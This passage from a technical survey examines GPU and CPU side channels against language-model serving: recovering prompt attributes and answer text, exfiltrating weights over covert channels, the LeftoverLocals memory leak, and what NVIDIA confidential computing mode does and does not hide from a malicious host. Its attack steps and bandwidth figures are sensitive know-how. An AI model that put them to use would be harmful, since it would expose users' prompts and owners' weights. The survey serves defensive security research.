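| Topic or attribute | 90.9% on average (Chen and colleagues) | Sparse attention, public fixed instructions, shared undivided GPU, training on similar questions |
| Text of the answer | 87.3% of tokens on average (Chen and colleagues) | All of those, plus a separate reading for each token and a limited set of candidate tokens |

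The length of an answer is the easiest thing to recover, because the spy only needs to find where the answer starts and ends, and this does not require a special kind of model. Several teams have measured length through unrelated channels.

Attributes are harder to infer because the attack works only if the model uses sparse attention or expert routing and the attacker has prepared a list of possible answers. The high scores mostly come from questions that resemble the training data. In *MoEcho*, accuracy fell from 99.9% to 56.5% on free-form prompts, which is the best available indication of how the attacks perform on less familiar questions. Still, an attacker who can identify which of 116 illnesses a patient has about half the time learns a great deal about that patient.

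Text is the hardest information to recover, and recovering it depends on the most conditions. Neither attack recovers the exact text of a prompt. Prefill combines all the prompt's tokens into one set of counts, from which the attacks infer attributes. During decode, the spy gets a new reading for each token of the answer. The model's answer is therefore more exposed than the user's question, although answers often repeat what the user asked.

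## Can weights be stolen this way, and what is a stolen architecture worth?

Unlike prompts and answers, which belong to a model's users, the weights belong to its owner. A dense layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights, or 268 million bits at 16 bits per weight. The layer's shape is just two numbers, which fit in 26 bits. The attacks in the earlier sections recover facts about shape, and most could not recover weights however long they ran.

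### Why a trace shows shape but not values

Side channels can recover secret numbers when those numbers affect what the hardware does. Han and Talbot (2026), in *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks*, recovered a complete 128-bit key for AES, a standard encryption method, by timing an H100. The last step of a common AES implementation reads table entries that depend on the key, and some combinations of entries take slightly longer to read than others. For each byte of the key, the researchers predicted the read times for all 256 possible values and chose the value whose predictions best matched the measured times. They needed 1 million or 25 million measurements, depending on the table's layout, and took them under clean conditions, directly from the kernel.

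This method fails on a dense layer because every guess at a weight predicts the same running time. Two fine-tuned copies of a model launch the same kernels and move the same amount of data, so an attacker who averages out noise by taking more readings still can't tell them apart.

Software that skips multiplications by zero is a partial exception. Its timing can reveal how many weights are zero, and perhaps where they are, but not the values of the others.

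A GPU's power draw does depend on the values it processes, but at the *Hot Pixels* attack's rate of 0.1 bits per second, reading 7 billion 16-bit weights would take about 35,000 years. Even the shortest power reading on an H100 is an average over 25 milliseconds, in which the chip can perform 25 trillion operations at its peak rate.

Attackers with physical access can measure much finer detail. *Guess My Weight* (2026) describes recovering a single 32-bit weight from power measurements, and Mohammadi and colleagues cite BarraCUDA, an attack that used an electromagnetic probe to recover the weights of convolutional layers on NVIDIA GPUs.

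### How long would it take to send the weights?

Covert channels give a more generous estimate of what an attacker could extract, because the sender can read the weights and deliberately transmit them. The memory-barrier channel that Gu and colleagues built between MIG instances had a peak capacity of 1,570 bits per second after allowing for errors. For a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights, the calculation is

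7,000,000,000 × 16 = 112,000,000,000 bits

112,000,000,000 ÷ 1,570 ≈ 71,300,000 seconds ≈ 826 days ≈ 2.26 years.

Storing the weights in 4 bits each would cut this to about seven months. A spy that only watches an honest victim learns far less. Gu and colleagues used the same signal passively to identify which of 20 models was running, which gave them about 4.3 bits of information and nothing about the weights.

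Other covert channels are much faster or slower. The table uses four of them: the 20-bit-per-second channel that Song and colleagues achieved between GPUs, the fastest channel in *PAGE404*, the channel through shared address translations that Wang and Oswald describe, and the channel that Han and Talbot built inside the SMs.

| Covert channel | How the programs share hardware | Bits per second | Time for 7 billion 16-bit weights |
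|---|---|---|---|
| Delays in main memory | Separate GPUs | 20 | 177 years |
| Memory barriers | Separate MIG instances | 1,570 | 2.26 years |
| Page-migration counters | Separate MIG instances | 15,500 | 84 days |
| Address translations | MPS | 81,000 | 16 days |
| Cache lookups inside each SM | MPS | 44 million | 42 minutes |

The fastest channel uses the hardware that checks whether data is in an SM's own cache. This hardware handles one read instruction at a time for the whole SM, so a sender can delay the receiver by issuing reads that take as long as possible to check. On an H100, each of the 132 SMs can carry a separate signal at about one bit every 3 microseconds. The error rate was below 1%. At 1%, about 15% of the 16-bit weights would arrive with at least one wrong bit. The sender would therefore need an error-correcting code, which would add minutes to the transfer. Han and Talbot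 found that the channel became faster with each GPU generation, from 20 million bits per second on the V100 to 27 million on the A100 and 44 million on the H100.

A channel's slowness therefore does not protect weights in general. They are protected better by the fact that a model without malicious code does not transmit them. To use any of these channels, the attacker must first get malicious code into the victim's program, and that code could also send the weights over the network unless the operator blocks or monitors outgoing traffic.

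An attacker may also need far fewer than 7 billion weights. *Kraken* (2026), a study of electromagnetic attacks, points out that many companies adapt a public model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to some of them. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a correction of rank 8 consists of two thin matrices with

2 × 8 × 4,096 = 65,536 numbers,

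or 0.4% of the original 16.8 million. A model with 64 such corrections has about 4.2 million private numbers. The memory-barrier channel could send them in 12 hours, although it would still need a malicious sender.

### Has anyone recovered weights from a GPU in software?

No published attack seems to recover the weights of a realistic network from a GPU through a software side channel alone. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) explains that full weight recovery by software has received less attention because the leaks are smaller and harder to exploit. It cites a software attack on an x86 CPU that recovered the weights of a toy network by changing the settings of the floating-point unit, and presents another software attack on CPUs that exploits activation functions.

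Researchers have copied complete models from GPU systems by reading the data itself rather than inferring it from side channels. Anwar and colleagues describe an attack called Hermes, which required access to the hardware and reconstructed models without loss by recording unencrypted traffic between the CPU and GPU. A program can also sometimes read another program's data if the GPU fails to erase it.

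### LeftoverLocals: reading data instead of inferring it

In *LeftoverLocals* (2024), Sorensen and Khlaaf showed that programs on some GPUs could read data that other programs had left behind. This is a direct disclosure rather than a side channel, because the attacker reads the actual values instead of inferring them from timing or power.

The flaw concerned local memory, a small, fast store inside each of the GPU's compute units (the equivalent of NVIDIA's SMs). Kernels use it for numbers they need repeatedly, such as pieces of a weight matrix. Affected GPUs did not clear it between kernels, so a kernel could read whatever the previous one had left there, even if the two belonged to different users or ran in different containers. The attacker only needed to be able to run ordinary GPU programs.

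Trail of Bits' post of the same name (2024) describes a demonstration on an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT. This GPU has 84 compute units with 64 KB of local memory each, so a spy could read about 5 MB at a time. The victim was a chatbot running a public language model with 7 billion weights. The attack had two steps:

1. **Identify the model.** Each of the model's 33 or so layers left about 2.5 MB of weights behind, or around 80 MB in total. The researchers considered this enough to recognise a public model, which the attacker could then download.
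2. **Recover the answer.** The model's last layer multiplies a short list of numbers by a large matrix to choose the next token. The matrix took up about 128 MB, far too much for local memory, but the list took up only about 4 KB and fitted completely. The attacker read the list and repeated the multiplication with the downloaded matrix.

The spy recovered the text of the answers with occasional repeated, missing or wrong words. It once produced "Facebook" in place of another company's name. The researchers had replaced the chatbot software's multiplication kernel with one that kept the whole list in local memory. They said the attack would also work on the original kernel but would need more complicated algebra.

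Even this leak did not give the attacker all the weights. At five bits each, 7 billion weights occupy more than 4 GB, so 80 MB is less than 2% of the model. Repeated readings would probably return much the same fragments, because the spy program could run only after a kernel had finished and could read only what that kernel left at the end. If the model had been private, the attacker could not have downloaded the matrix needed to decode the answers this way.

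Trail of Bits tested 11 devices from seven manufacturers. The table shows the position in January 2024, with later information for AMD.

| Manufacturer | Affected? | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | Yes | Optional protective mode, from May 2024 |
| Apple | Yes | Fixed in A17 and M3 chips; one older iPad no longer leaked, but an M2 MacBook Air still did |
| Qualcomm | Yes | Firmware update for some devices |
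| Imagination | Some GPUs, according to Google | Driver update in December 2023 |
| NVIDIA and Arm | No, according to both companies | None needed |
| Intel | No leak found in testing | None needed |

Trail of Bits suggests that NVIDIA may have avoided the flaw because researchers had found similar leaks on its GPUs years earlier.

The basic remedy is to clear local memory after each kernel, before any other program can run. One set of AMD drivers already did this, but used a separate kernel to do it, so a spy's kernel could run between the victim's kernel and the clearing one. According to AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks*, the company's new mode stops programs from running on the GPU at the same time and clears leftover data between them. An administrator has to turn it on, and it slows down GPUs that would otherwise run several programs at once. Drivers with the fix reached many of AMD's consumer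 cards only in 2025.

AMD disclosed a related flaw that year in *Cross-Process GPU Memory Disclosure*. Its Linux drivers did not always clear the GPU's main memory before giving it to another program. This could be more serious for weights, since main memory holds the whole model. AMD fixed the flaw in Linux kernel 6.10 and in later driver updates, and believes products using ROCm, its GPU computing software, are not affected.

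### What can an attacker do with an architecture?

Architecture is most useful to an attacker when it identifies a published model. The attacker can then download every weight if the victim runs that model unchanged, and still gets most of what the model learned if the victim has fine-tuned it. Anwar and colleagues argue that this reduces the need to steal parameters. A copy of the model also helps with other attacks. *SPARLEAK* and *MoEcho* both used one to train the classifiers that recovered prompts and answers.

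Gu and colleagues note that some services choose a model for each request based on its content, so an attacker who identifies the model also learns what kind of request the user made.

Another use is to create adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that cause a model to make mistakes. An attacker who cannot inspect the victim's model can design the changes on substitute models and hope that they also fool the victim. This works better if the substitutes belong to the same family. Patwari and colleagues, who identified model families from memory use on small devices, tested the benefit on a DenseNet image-recognition network:

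| Attacker's substitute models | Victim's accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 83% |
| Wrong family | 51% |
| Correct family | 28% |

The researchers say that knowing the family doubles the attack's effectiveness. Measured by lost accuracy, the increase is about 1.7 times, because the attack already lowers accuracy by 32 percentage points with the wrong family and lowers it by 55 with the right one. The side channel itself probably adds less than this, since an attacker without it would sometimes guess the right family and could also combine substitutes from several families.

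Knowing the architecture can also help an attacker copy a model by querying it. The simplest method is to train a substitute on the victim's answers, and the architecture reduces the number of designs to try. Patwari and colleagues describe earlier work by Duddu and colleagues, who estimated a network's depth from its response time and then searched for a similar architecture. The attacker still needs enough queries, and Anwar and colleagues warn that a substitute trained on too few may perform poorly on new inputs.

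A more exact method treats the weights as unknowns and solves for them using the victim model's outputs. To set up the problem, the attacker needs to know the layers and their widths. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* cites a study in which Canales-Martínez and colleagues completed one difficult step, finding a sign for each neuron, in about 30 minutes for a network with 1.2 million parameters. A language model with 7 billion parameters is almost 6,000 times larger, so knowing the architecture alone does not make this method practical for such models.

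The value of a stolen architecture depends on whether it was secret. Many deployed models use published designs, and an attacker who spies on one learns only which public design the victim chose. A company's private design is worth more but is much harder to recover, and an attacker who reconstructed one would still have to collect data and train the model. Mohammadi and colleagues cite an estimate of more than $100 million for training models such as GPT-4, and knowing the architecture would save the attacker little of that.

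## What does confidential computing mode shut off?

NVIDIA designed confidential computing (CC) mode to stop the host from reading a customer's weights and prompts in memory. The mode works only with a confidential virtual machine (CVM) on an Intel or AMD processor that supports one. It is meant to protect against an attacker who controls the host's operating system, hypervisor and firmware, and who can record the traffic between CPU and GPU. It is not designed to stop the host from shutting the victim down, or to withstand someone who opens the chip's package and probes it.

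Most public information about the mode comes from NVIDIA. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) is the company's own overview. Two outside studies provide some checks. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), a team from IBM and Ohio State University examined an H100 by scanning its registers and modifying the open-source parts of its driver. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measures the mode's speed on B200 GPUs. Asad and Grunseid assumed the mode was secure, but some of their measurements are relevant to its security.

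### One customer per GPU

In CC mode, the operator assigns a whole GPU to one CVM, an arrangement called passthrough. A server can run several CVMs, each with its own GPU, but no other tenant can launch a kernel on the victim's GPU. This removes the conditions that most of the attacks in earlier sections need. A spy in another virtual machine gets no turns on the victim's GPU to measure, shares no L2 cache with the victim, and cannot query the GPU's free memory. The cache attack in *Spy in the GPU-box* also requires GPUs to read each other's memory, which the single-GPU mode does not allow.

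CC mode protects a virtual machine from outsiders but doesn't protect its users from one another. If a customer lets several people run programs inside one CVM, those programs still share the GPU. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes list MPS and CUDA's event timing, the clock that TimeSlice-Sandwich used, as unsupported in CC mode (NVIDIA, 2025). These restrictions would hamper a user who tried to spy on the others.

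It is unclear whether the timing restriction is a lasting defence. NVIDIA says a future release might enable both features, while Asad and Grunseid describe event timing as deliberately disabled to prevent timing side channels. A spy would have another clock in any case, because the GPU's global timer still worked when Asad and Grunseid used it to time their own tests.

### Performance counters

According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, full CC mode disables the performance counters. This goes further than NVIDIA's 2019 driver restriction, which an administrator can lift. In CC mode, even a spy who administers a virtual machine, as in *NVBleed*, cannot read the counters.

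Asad and Grunseid found that NVIDIA's profiler Nsight Systems still started on a B200 in CC mode but turned off its tracing of GPU activity. That agrees with NVIDIA's description, but it tests the profiler, not the counters. A stricter test would try to read the counters without NVIDIA's software.

### A firewall around registers and memory

The CPU reaches a GPU through ranges of addresses called base address registers (BARs). One range, BAR0, leads to the GPU's control registers, which hold its settings and status, and another leads to its memory. The host's administrator can read and change both unless CC mode is on. In CC mode, a firewall blocks access to most of the registers and the whole protected region of memory, which holds the victim's code and data.

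Confidential computing mode protects data inside the GPU mainly through access control rather than encryption. NVIDIA leaves the H100's main memory unencrypted because it sits in the same package as the processor, where everyday tapping tools can't reach it. Hardware rules keep the data from leaving in readable form. Gu and colleagues explain that once a compute engine has used protected memory, any attempt to access memory outside that region causes a fault. Engines that move data out, such as the copy engines, encrypt it first.

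The IBM and Ohio State team acted as a malicious host to find out how much the firewall hides. They read every address in the H100's BAR0 range, once with CC mode off and once with it on. The range covers 16 MB, so each pass took 4,194,304 four-byte reads.

| Result of the read | CC mode off | CC mode on |
|---|---|---|
| Non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 reads) |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| Error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

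The 99.78% figure slightly overstates the firewall's effect, because most addresses returned an error or a zero even with CC mode off. A fairer measure is the number of non-zero values, which still fell by 99.7%, from about 333,000 to 1,042.

The meaning of most of the remaining 1,042 values is unknown because NVIDIA does not publish the register specifications. Gu and colleagues call on the company to explain what the registers do and why the host needs them. A register is useful as a side channel only if its value changes with the victim's work, and the scan did not test for this. The scan could also have missed some exposed registers, because one that contained zero would look the same as a hidden one.

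The researchers did find one register that the host can read and that changes while programs run. It holds a pointer that advances whenever the GPU logs a memory fault, such as when a program tries to use an invalid address. They consider the risk low because such faults are rare.

### Encrypted transfers

The processor does not let the GPU read a CVM's private memory, so data has to pass through ordinary shared memory, which the host can also read. The driver inside the CVM and the GPU first agree on a secret, from which they derive 44 keys on an H100 for different kinds of traffic. Sending data to the GPU then takes three steps:

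1. The driver encrypts the data and places it in a bounce buffer in shared memory.
2. One of the GPU's engines fetches the encrypted data and checks that nobody has altered it.
3. The engine decrypts the data into the protected region.

Results return by the same steps in reverse. The encryption uses a number that changes with every message, so two identical prompts produce different encrypted data. The changing number also makes the GPU reject an old message that the host sends again.

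Confidential computing mode encrypts transfers, which stops attacks such as Hermes that relied on unencrypted traffic. Encryption doesn't hide that a transfer happened, and Gu and colleagues found that the host can still see some timing and metadata.

Outsiders have verified only part of this encryption. The IBM and Ohio State team read the driver's open source code and inspected shared memory, which confirmed that the driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GPU. They could not trace how CUDA programs send weights, prompts and kernels, because NVIDIA keeps that code closed. They saw CUDA request encryption keys, but had to infer how it used them.

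Asad and Grunseid copied 8.25 GiB of data from a B200 to a CVM and monitored the software library that decrypts such transfers. The library handled 8.44 GiB in 17,505 calls, enough to account for the whole copy. This suggests that bulk data travels encrypted, but the experiment did not test the smaller messages that launch kernels.

Blackwell GPUs can also encrypt the PCIe link in hardware, which would make bounce buffers unnecessary. The CPU and any PCIe switch in between must support the same standard. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur described this as a future option for the B200. Asad and Grunseid's B200 system still used bounce buffers in 2026.

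### Management access

Most servers contain a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that lets technicians monitor and repair the machine remotely. It can normally read a GPU's temperature and performance counters and update the GPU's firmware. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, a GPU in CC mode blocks every management path that could reach a customer's data and limits the others to basic information about the card's health. It also disables JTAG, a hardware interface for debugging chips.

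A BMC with full access is closer to a back door than a side channel, although NVIDIA's white paper discusses it under side-channel attacks. Cutting that access removes a direct route to the counters. The paper does not define "card health", which could plausibly include temperature or power, so the restriction may not close the channels that rely on telemetry.

The host also loses its usual source of telemetry. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* describes a reference design in which the NVIDIA driver runs only inside the confidential virtual machine. In that design, the host has no driver, so nvidia-smi cannot list the victim's programs or memory use from the host.

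### Clearing leftover data

A GPU could also leak data left over from its previous user, as in *LeftoverLocals*. NVIDIA says the H100's firmware clears the GPU's state and memory when the GPU starts in CC mode, and again after the customer's virtual machine shuts down. The encryption keys disappear when the virtual machine shuts down or the GPU resets.

The driver also clears memory during normal operation. Gu and colleagues found that when the driver frees memory pages on the H100, it sends the GPU's security processor a series of signed commands to overwrite the pages with zeros. Because the commands are signed, the GPU can detect any changes the host makes to them. The researchers observed the driver preparing and signing these commands, but did not report inspecting the memory afterwards to confirm that the data was gone.

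### A mode that turns the counters back on

NVIDIA offers a variant of CC mode, called CC-DevTools, for developers who need to profile their programs. NVIDIA's introduction to the H100 describes this mode as having "security protections disabled", but Nertney and Mandakolathur write in the newer white paper that the encryption and bounce buffers stay on and only the counters become available. Under either description, CC-DevTools is unsuitable for real data.

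The danger is that the host chooses the mode. A malicious operator could start the GPU in DevTools mode and tell the customer that full protection was on. The customer can detect this through attestation, a procedure in which the GPU proves its identity and settings:

1. NVIDIA builds a unique secret key into each GPU during manufacture. The customer's verification software checks a chain of certificates that links this key to NVIDIA, and asks an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked.
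2. The GPU signs a report containing up to 64 measurements, which are cryptographic fingerprints of its firmware and configuration.
3. The software compares these with the values that NVIDIA publishes for approved versions. If any differ, it rejects the GPU.

NVIDIA says a GPU in DevTools mode fails attestation. In full CC mode, the driver refuses to run work until the verification software or the user marks the GPU as ready. In DevTools mode, the GPU is already marked as ready when it starts, so a customer who skips attestation can run work without being warned.

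Customers can protect themselves by releasing secrets only after attestation succeeds. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes a set-up in which the CVM receives the key to an encrypted model only after both the CPU and GPU have passed attestation. The host cannot then quietly change the mode during a run, because the change takes effect only after a reset, which destroys the session keys.

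Attestation proves that a GPU is running approved firmware with approved settings, but it cannot prove that the design has no side channels. It also requires the customer to trust NVIDIA, which issues the certificates and decides which measurements are correct.

### Differences between Hopper and Blackwell

The two generations offer similar protection for a single GPU. They differ more when a model needs several.

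| | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200) |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment of several GPUs | All eight in a server to one CVM | Up to eight to one CVM |
| Traffic over NVLink | Unencrypted | Encrypted |
| Traffic between CPU and GPU | Bounce buffers | Bounce buffers, with link encryption as an alternative |
| Replacing keys during a run (August 2025) | With a single GPU only | Not supported |
| Outside evidence | Register scan and driver study | Performance study |

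Hopper's multi-GPU mode, Protected PCIe, encrypts traffic to and from the CPU but leaves traffic between the GPUs unencrypted. Blackwell GPUs have dedicated hardware that encrypts NVLink traffic at close to full speed, according to a reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*.

This feature became available after the chips. In August 2025, NVIDIA's software still allowed a Blackwell customer only one GPU per CVM. A user in the forum thread later confirmed that eight B200s were working together with encryption, and NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its confidential container system, published in 2026, list this setup as supported. Asad and Grunseid found that jobs on several B200s slowed down more when they sent more data over NVLink, as expected if the GPUs were encrypting it.

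NVLink encryption matters less for software side channels than it might seem from the table. In both generations, CC mode assigns all the connected GPUs to one customer, which stops the timing attack in *NVBleed* because no other tenant is using them. Encryption would not have stopped it, because the attack measured when traffic occurred without reading any of it. Encryption mainly protects against someone who taps the connection or compromises a switch.

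Blackwell products also differ. The RTX PRO 6000 keeps its memory in chips outside the processor's package, where it is easier to tap, so the card encrypts everything it sends to them. NVIDIA's 2026 release notes list the card only for CVMs with a single GPU.

### MIG and CC mode remain incompatible

Since the H100, NVIDIA has said it aims to support confidential computing on part of a GPU. The forum thread *MIG + Confidential Computing* quotes an NVIDIA document that describes an H100 divided by MIG among several confidential virtual machines. But when the user who started the thread tried to enable MIG in CC mode, the GPU reported that it was unsupported. A reply confirmed that the combination was unsupported, "regardless of advertising".

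NVIDIA's newest documentation still rules out the combination. Its configuration template for confidential containers, part of a reference design last updated on 1 June 2026, says "MIG not supported; vGPU not supported" (vGPU is NVIDIA's software for sharing a GPU among virtual machines). The accompanying release notes list only whole-GPU passthrough. In the forum thread *Multi-Tenant Support in NVIDIA Confidential Computing (CC) on a Single GPU*, another user points out that NVIDIA's first white paper on the subject showed several tenants sharing one GPU, but the later one omits this case.

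*Behind Bars* found no driver that supported MIG with CC mode, and these documents suggest that this is still true. For now, this restriction protects customers, because a spy cannot use memory barriers to detect kernel launches from a neighbouring instance if the victim's GPU has no instances. If NVIDIA allows the combination, researchers will have to retest the MIG attacks, because encrypting traffic outside the GPU would not remove contention inside it.

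### Vera Rubin

NVIDIA's next GPU generation, Rubin, extends confidential computing from a server to a whole rack. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists Rubin GPUs alongside Hopper and Blackwell, and VentureBeat reports that the Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. But in May 2026, Red Hat (2026) described Rubin support as still to come, and NVIDIA's release notes for confidential containers do not list Rubin as supported hardware.

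Encryption across the rack would let a customer run a much larger model without exposing its data on the connections. These announcements don't specify which registers or health readings the host will be able to see, and no outside team appears to have published a test like the H100 register scan.

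## What can still be observed in confidential computing mode?

In CC mode, no other tenant can run code on the victim's GPU, so the most capable remaining observer is the host. Every prompt, answer and command sent between the confidential virtual machine (CVM) and the GPU passes through memory that the host can read. The host can see when data moves, how much moves and in what order, but it cannot decrypt the contents.

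### What encryption leaves visible

According to Asad and Grunseid, the driver encrypts bulk copies with AES-GCM. The output is as long as the input plus a short, fixed-length tag, so the encryption hides a message's contents but not its size.

Suppose a language model receives a 1,000-token prompt as a list of four-byte numbers and returns each token of its answer as soon as it is ready. The host would see about 4,000 bytes go to the GPU and then one small message come back per token. It could count those messages to learn the length of the answer, although a server that handles many users together would mix their messages. This is an inference from how the encryption works, not a published attack.

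The host could probably also learn the model's total size by adding up the transfer sizes as the weights load. Individual tables of weights may be harder to distinguish. In Asad and Grunseid's copying test, the encryption library handled about half a megabyte per call, so a 32 MiB table would probably be transferred in more than 60 pieces. A pause or a shorter last piece might still show where one table ends and the next begins.

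The host could probably also time kernel launches, although accounts differ on how they reach the GPU. Asad and Grunseid write that every launch crosses an encrypted channel to the GPU's system processor, a small controller that takes commands from the driver. Gu and colleagues, who examined the H100, could not trace the launches and suspected that a security processor fetches them instead.

### Readable details in the H100's traffic

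Gu and colleagues found that the driver leaves some information unencrypted on the paths they could trace.

| Traffic | What the host can observe | Proposed fix |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's requests to the system processor | Message headers and positions in the queue | Encrypt the headers |
| Small memory transfers by the driver | Whether a transfer is slow, and so probably large | Constant-time handling or added noise |
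| Setting up unified memory | Queue pointers and completion signals | Encrypt both |
| Clearing freed memory | Commands and completion signals | Stronger protection for both |
| Weights, prompts and kernels sent by CUDA | Unknown, because the code is closed | None proposed |

The driver encrypts the contents of each request to the system processor but not the header, which contains a sequence number and the number of queue slots the request fills. Gu and colleagues say that when a request fills more than one slot, its type can be inferred with high accuracy, but they give no figure. The system processor mainly initialises the GPU and manages its resources, so the headers probably reveal more about how the driver manages the GPU than about a user's text. The host can also change the queue positions, which might make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder requests.

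The timing signal comes from 4,394 transfers over the lifetime of one CVM, 3,941 to the GPU and 453 from it. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, while transfers of 4,096 bytes took clearly longer, so an observer could tell large transfers from small ones but not determine their exact sizes. The researchers did not use the signal to recover any secret. These were the driver's own transfers, and CUDA programs appear to send their weights and prompts by another route.

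The completion signals are semaphores, values in memory that one processor changes to signal to another that a task has finished. The H100's security processor can decrypt data but cannot encrypt it, so its semaphores stay readable. The driver also does not encrypt the commands that instruct this processor to clear freed memory, and a host could probably infer from them how much memory a program has released. That would reopen a coarse version of the memory channel, although software such as PyTorch would rarely trigger it because it keeps memory for reuse. A host could also forge a completion signal and cause the driver to treat memory as cleared before the GPU had finished clearing it.

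Gu and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA's security team but do not mention a reply. Newer drivers reserve two keys for clearing memory. One signs the commands. The other is unused, but the researchers guess that NVIDIA will eventually use it to encrypt the commands. That would not protect the semaphores, which travel in the other direction.

Encrypting the PCIe link in hardware would remove the shared buffer that the host can watch. Linux 6.19 added initial support for this in February 2026, but Gu and colleagues report that NVIDIA's 590 driver series still used shared buffers on Hopper and Blackwell.

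### Classifying images from kernel timing

The best evidence that a host could learn about inputs from timing predates NVIDIA's CC mode. In *Telekine* (2020), Hunt, Jia and colleagues assumed a trusted GPU that hid its memory and registers from the host. Such GPUs existed only as research proposals, so the team ran their attack on ordinary AMD GPUs, using only kernel completion times.

The victim was ResNet-50, which ran each layer as roughly one kernel. The attacker recorded kernel times for its own images and trained a classifier on those times to predict what kind of object an image showed, without needing the victim's training data.

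| Test | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| One image, two categories | 78% | 50% |
| One image, three categories | 55% | 33% |
| One image, four categories | 42% | 25% |
| 32 images, all from one of four categories | 65.4% | 25% |
| 32 images, 60% from one category | 41.0% | 25% |
| 32 images, 25% from one category | 29.3% | 25% |

Accuracy fell as the number of categories grew, but with 30 categories it was still more than 1.9 times chance. Batches helped the attacker when most of the images were alike, because the differences added up. The last row serves as a check, since an evenly mixed batch has no main category to find. Its 29.3% score suggests that a result a few points above chance means little.

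Hunt and colleagues think the GPU took a different amount of time to multiply by zero than by other numbers. Image networks produce many zeros between layers, and their positions depend on the image. When the researchers set every weight to zero, every multiplication gave zero regardless of the image, and the accuracy fell almost to chance.

Their preliminary tests found the attack much less powerful on NVIDIA GPUs, and no one appears to have repeated it on a GPU in CC mode, so the attack is weak evidence that an H100 leaks images. Models whose work depends more on their input may be easier targets. If software launches each expert of a mixture-of-experts model separately, a host that can time launches might see which tokens needed more experts, but this is also untested.

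### Sending everything on a fixed schedule

Telekine is also the name of the defence that Hunt and colleagues built. It makes the traffic look the same whatever the input:

1. The application runs on the user's own computer, and the cloud host only forwards encrypted messages between that computer and the GPU.
2. Telekine reduces everything the application asks of the GPU to kernel launches and data copies. It pads each launch to 320 bytes and splits or pads copies to a standard size.
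3. It sends launches and copies at fixed rates. If the application has nothing to send, Telekine sends an empty launch or dummy data instead.

An example schedule has 16 launches every 3 milliseconds and a 4 MB copy in each direction every 6 milliseconds. That comes to about 5,300 launches per second and 670 MB per second each way, even when the GPU is otherwise idle.

Normally, the copy of a result waits for the kernel that produces it, so the time of the copy reveals how long the kernel ran. Telekine copies the result buffer on schedule whether or not the kernel has finished. The user's computer checks a tag in each copy and discards the copy if the result is not ready.

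Training three image-recognition networks took 10% to 22% longer than on an unprotected GPU in the user's own machine, and analysing graphs took 18% to 41% longer. Classifying images in batches of 64 took up to 8% longer, with the user in Austin and the server in Dallas. A language model would probably slow down more, because it generates tokens one after another, and each token would need a round trip over the network if the user's computer had to direct every step.

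Telekine leaves the total running time visible unless the user chooses to disguise it. For ResNet-50, guesses based on the total time were barely better than chance, but for a language model the total time would reveal roughly how long the answer was. Different kinds of program also use different schedules, so the host can tell machine learning from graph analysis. Hunt and colleagues excluded power and temperature from their threat model.

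CC mode meets two of Telekine's requirements for the GPU by turning off the performance counters and keeping other tenants off the chip. Telekine also requires the GPU to accept empty launches and conceal when kernels finish, but NVIDIA does not appear to offer either as a protection. When Gu and colleagues traced unified memory on the H100, the GPU signaled finished work through encrypted semaphores in shared memory. The host cannot read their values but could probably see when they change.

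### Performance counters on the CPU

A GPU in CC mode depends on CPU software running inside the CVM. Every prompt and answer passes through that software, so a host that can spy on the CPU may not need to observe the GPU.

The CPU has its own performance counters. In *CounterSEVeillance* (2025), Gast, Weissteiner and colleagues found that the host could observe 228 of the 335 counter events they examined while a CVM ran on AMD processors with SEV-SNP, the current version of AMD's protection for CVMs. The CPU in Gu and colleagues' H100 server also used SEV-SNP.

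The host can make these counts very precise by single-stepping, or interrupting the CVM after every instruction. It can then tell which way the program went at an if-else instruction by checking whether the count of taken branches rose. Gast and colleagues used this to recover a 4,096-bit RSA key from a single signature in less than eight minutes, and succeeded with all ten keys they tried. They also found a six-digit one-time password in 31.1 guesses on average, compared with about 500,000 by trial and error.

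Gast and colleagues attacked only cryptographic or login code. A language model's serving software also contains branches that depend on the text, and the same method would probably reveal something about those branches, but they did not test this.

AMD had argued that counters were outside the scope of SEV-SNP because they reveal which code runs, and AMD considered only the data secret. The RSA attack contradicts this argument because the key determined which code ran. AMD confirmed the findings in May 2024 and planned to hide a CVM's counts from the host, as Intel's TDX already does.

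Hiding the counts would also stop cloud providers from using them to balance load and detect malicious programs. In *TEEcorrelate*, Weissteiner, Rauscher and colleagues propose a compromise in which the host would receive new counts only after the CVM had completed a set number of instructions, such as 1 million. Each count would also differ from the true value by a varying amount, up to 1,024 by default. The host would still see accurate trends over longer periods.

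The researchers calculated that known attacks, which now take between 0.58 and 429 seconds, would take at least a day under this design, and the attack on the RSA key would take more than two years. They estimate a slowdown of less than 0.09%, but the design requires new processor hardware. It would protect keys much better than it protects the length of an answer. A core that runs 3 billion instructions per second completes 1 million in a third of a millisecond, so the host could still see when the serving software was busy.

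### Reading prompts through the CPU's memory accesses

Before a language model processes a prompt, a tokenizer converts the text into numbers. The tokenizer usually runs on the CPU and looks up pieces of text in a table. It accesses different parts of the table for different words, and the host can observe some of those accesses even though it cannot read the memory.

In *TDXRay* (2026), Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues used this to recover prompts from a CVM protected by Intel TDX. *OTRO* (2026) explains how the attack works:

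1. The host temporarily blocks the CVM's access to selected memory pages, so that any attempt to use them causes a fault that the host can see.
2. It uses the CPU cache to narrow each access down to a block of 64 bytes.
3. It learns where the tokenizer keeps each entry by observing prompts that it already knows. This map stays valid until the software restarts.
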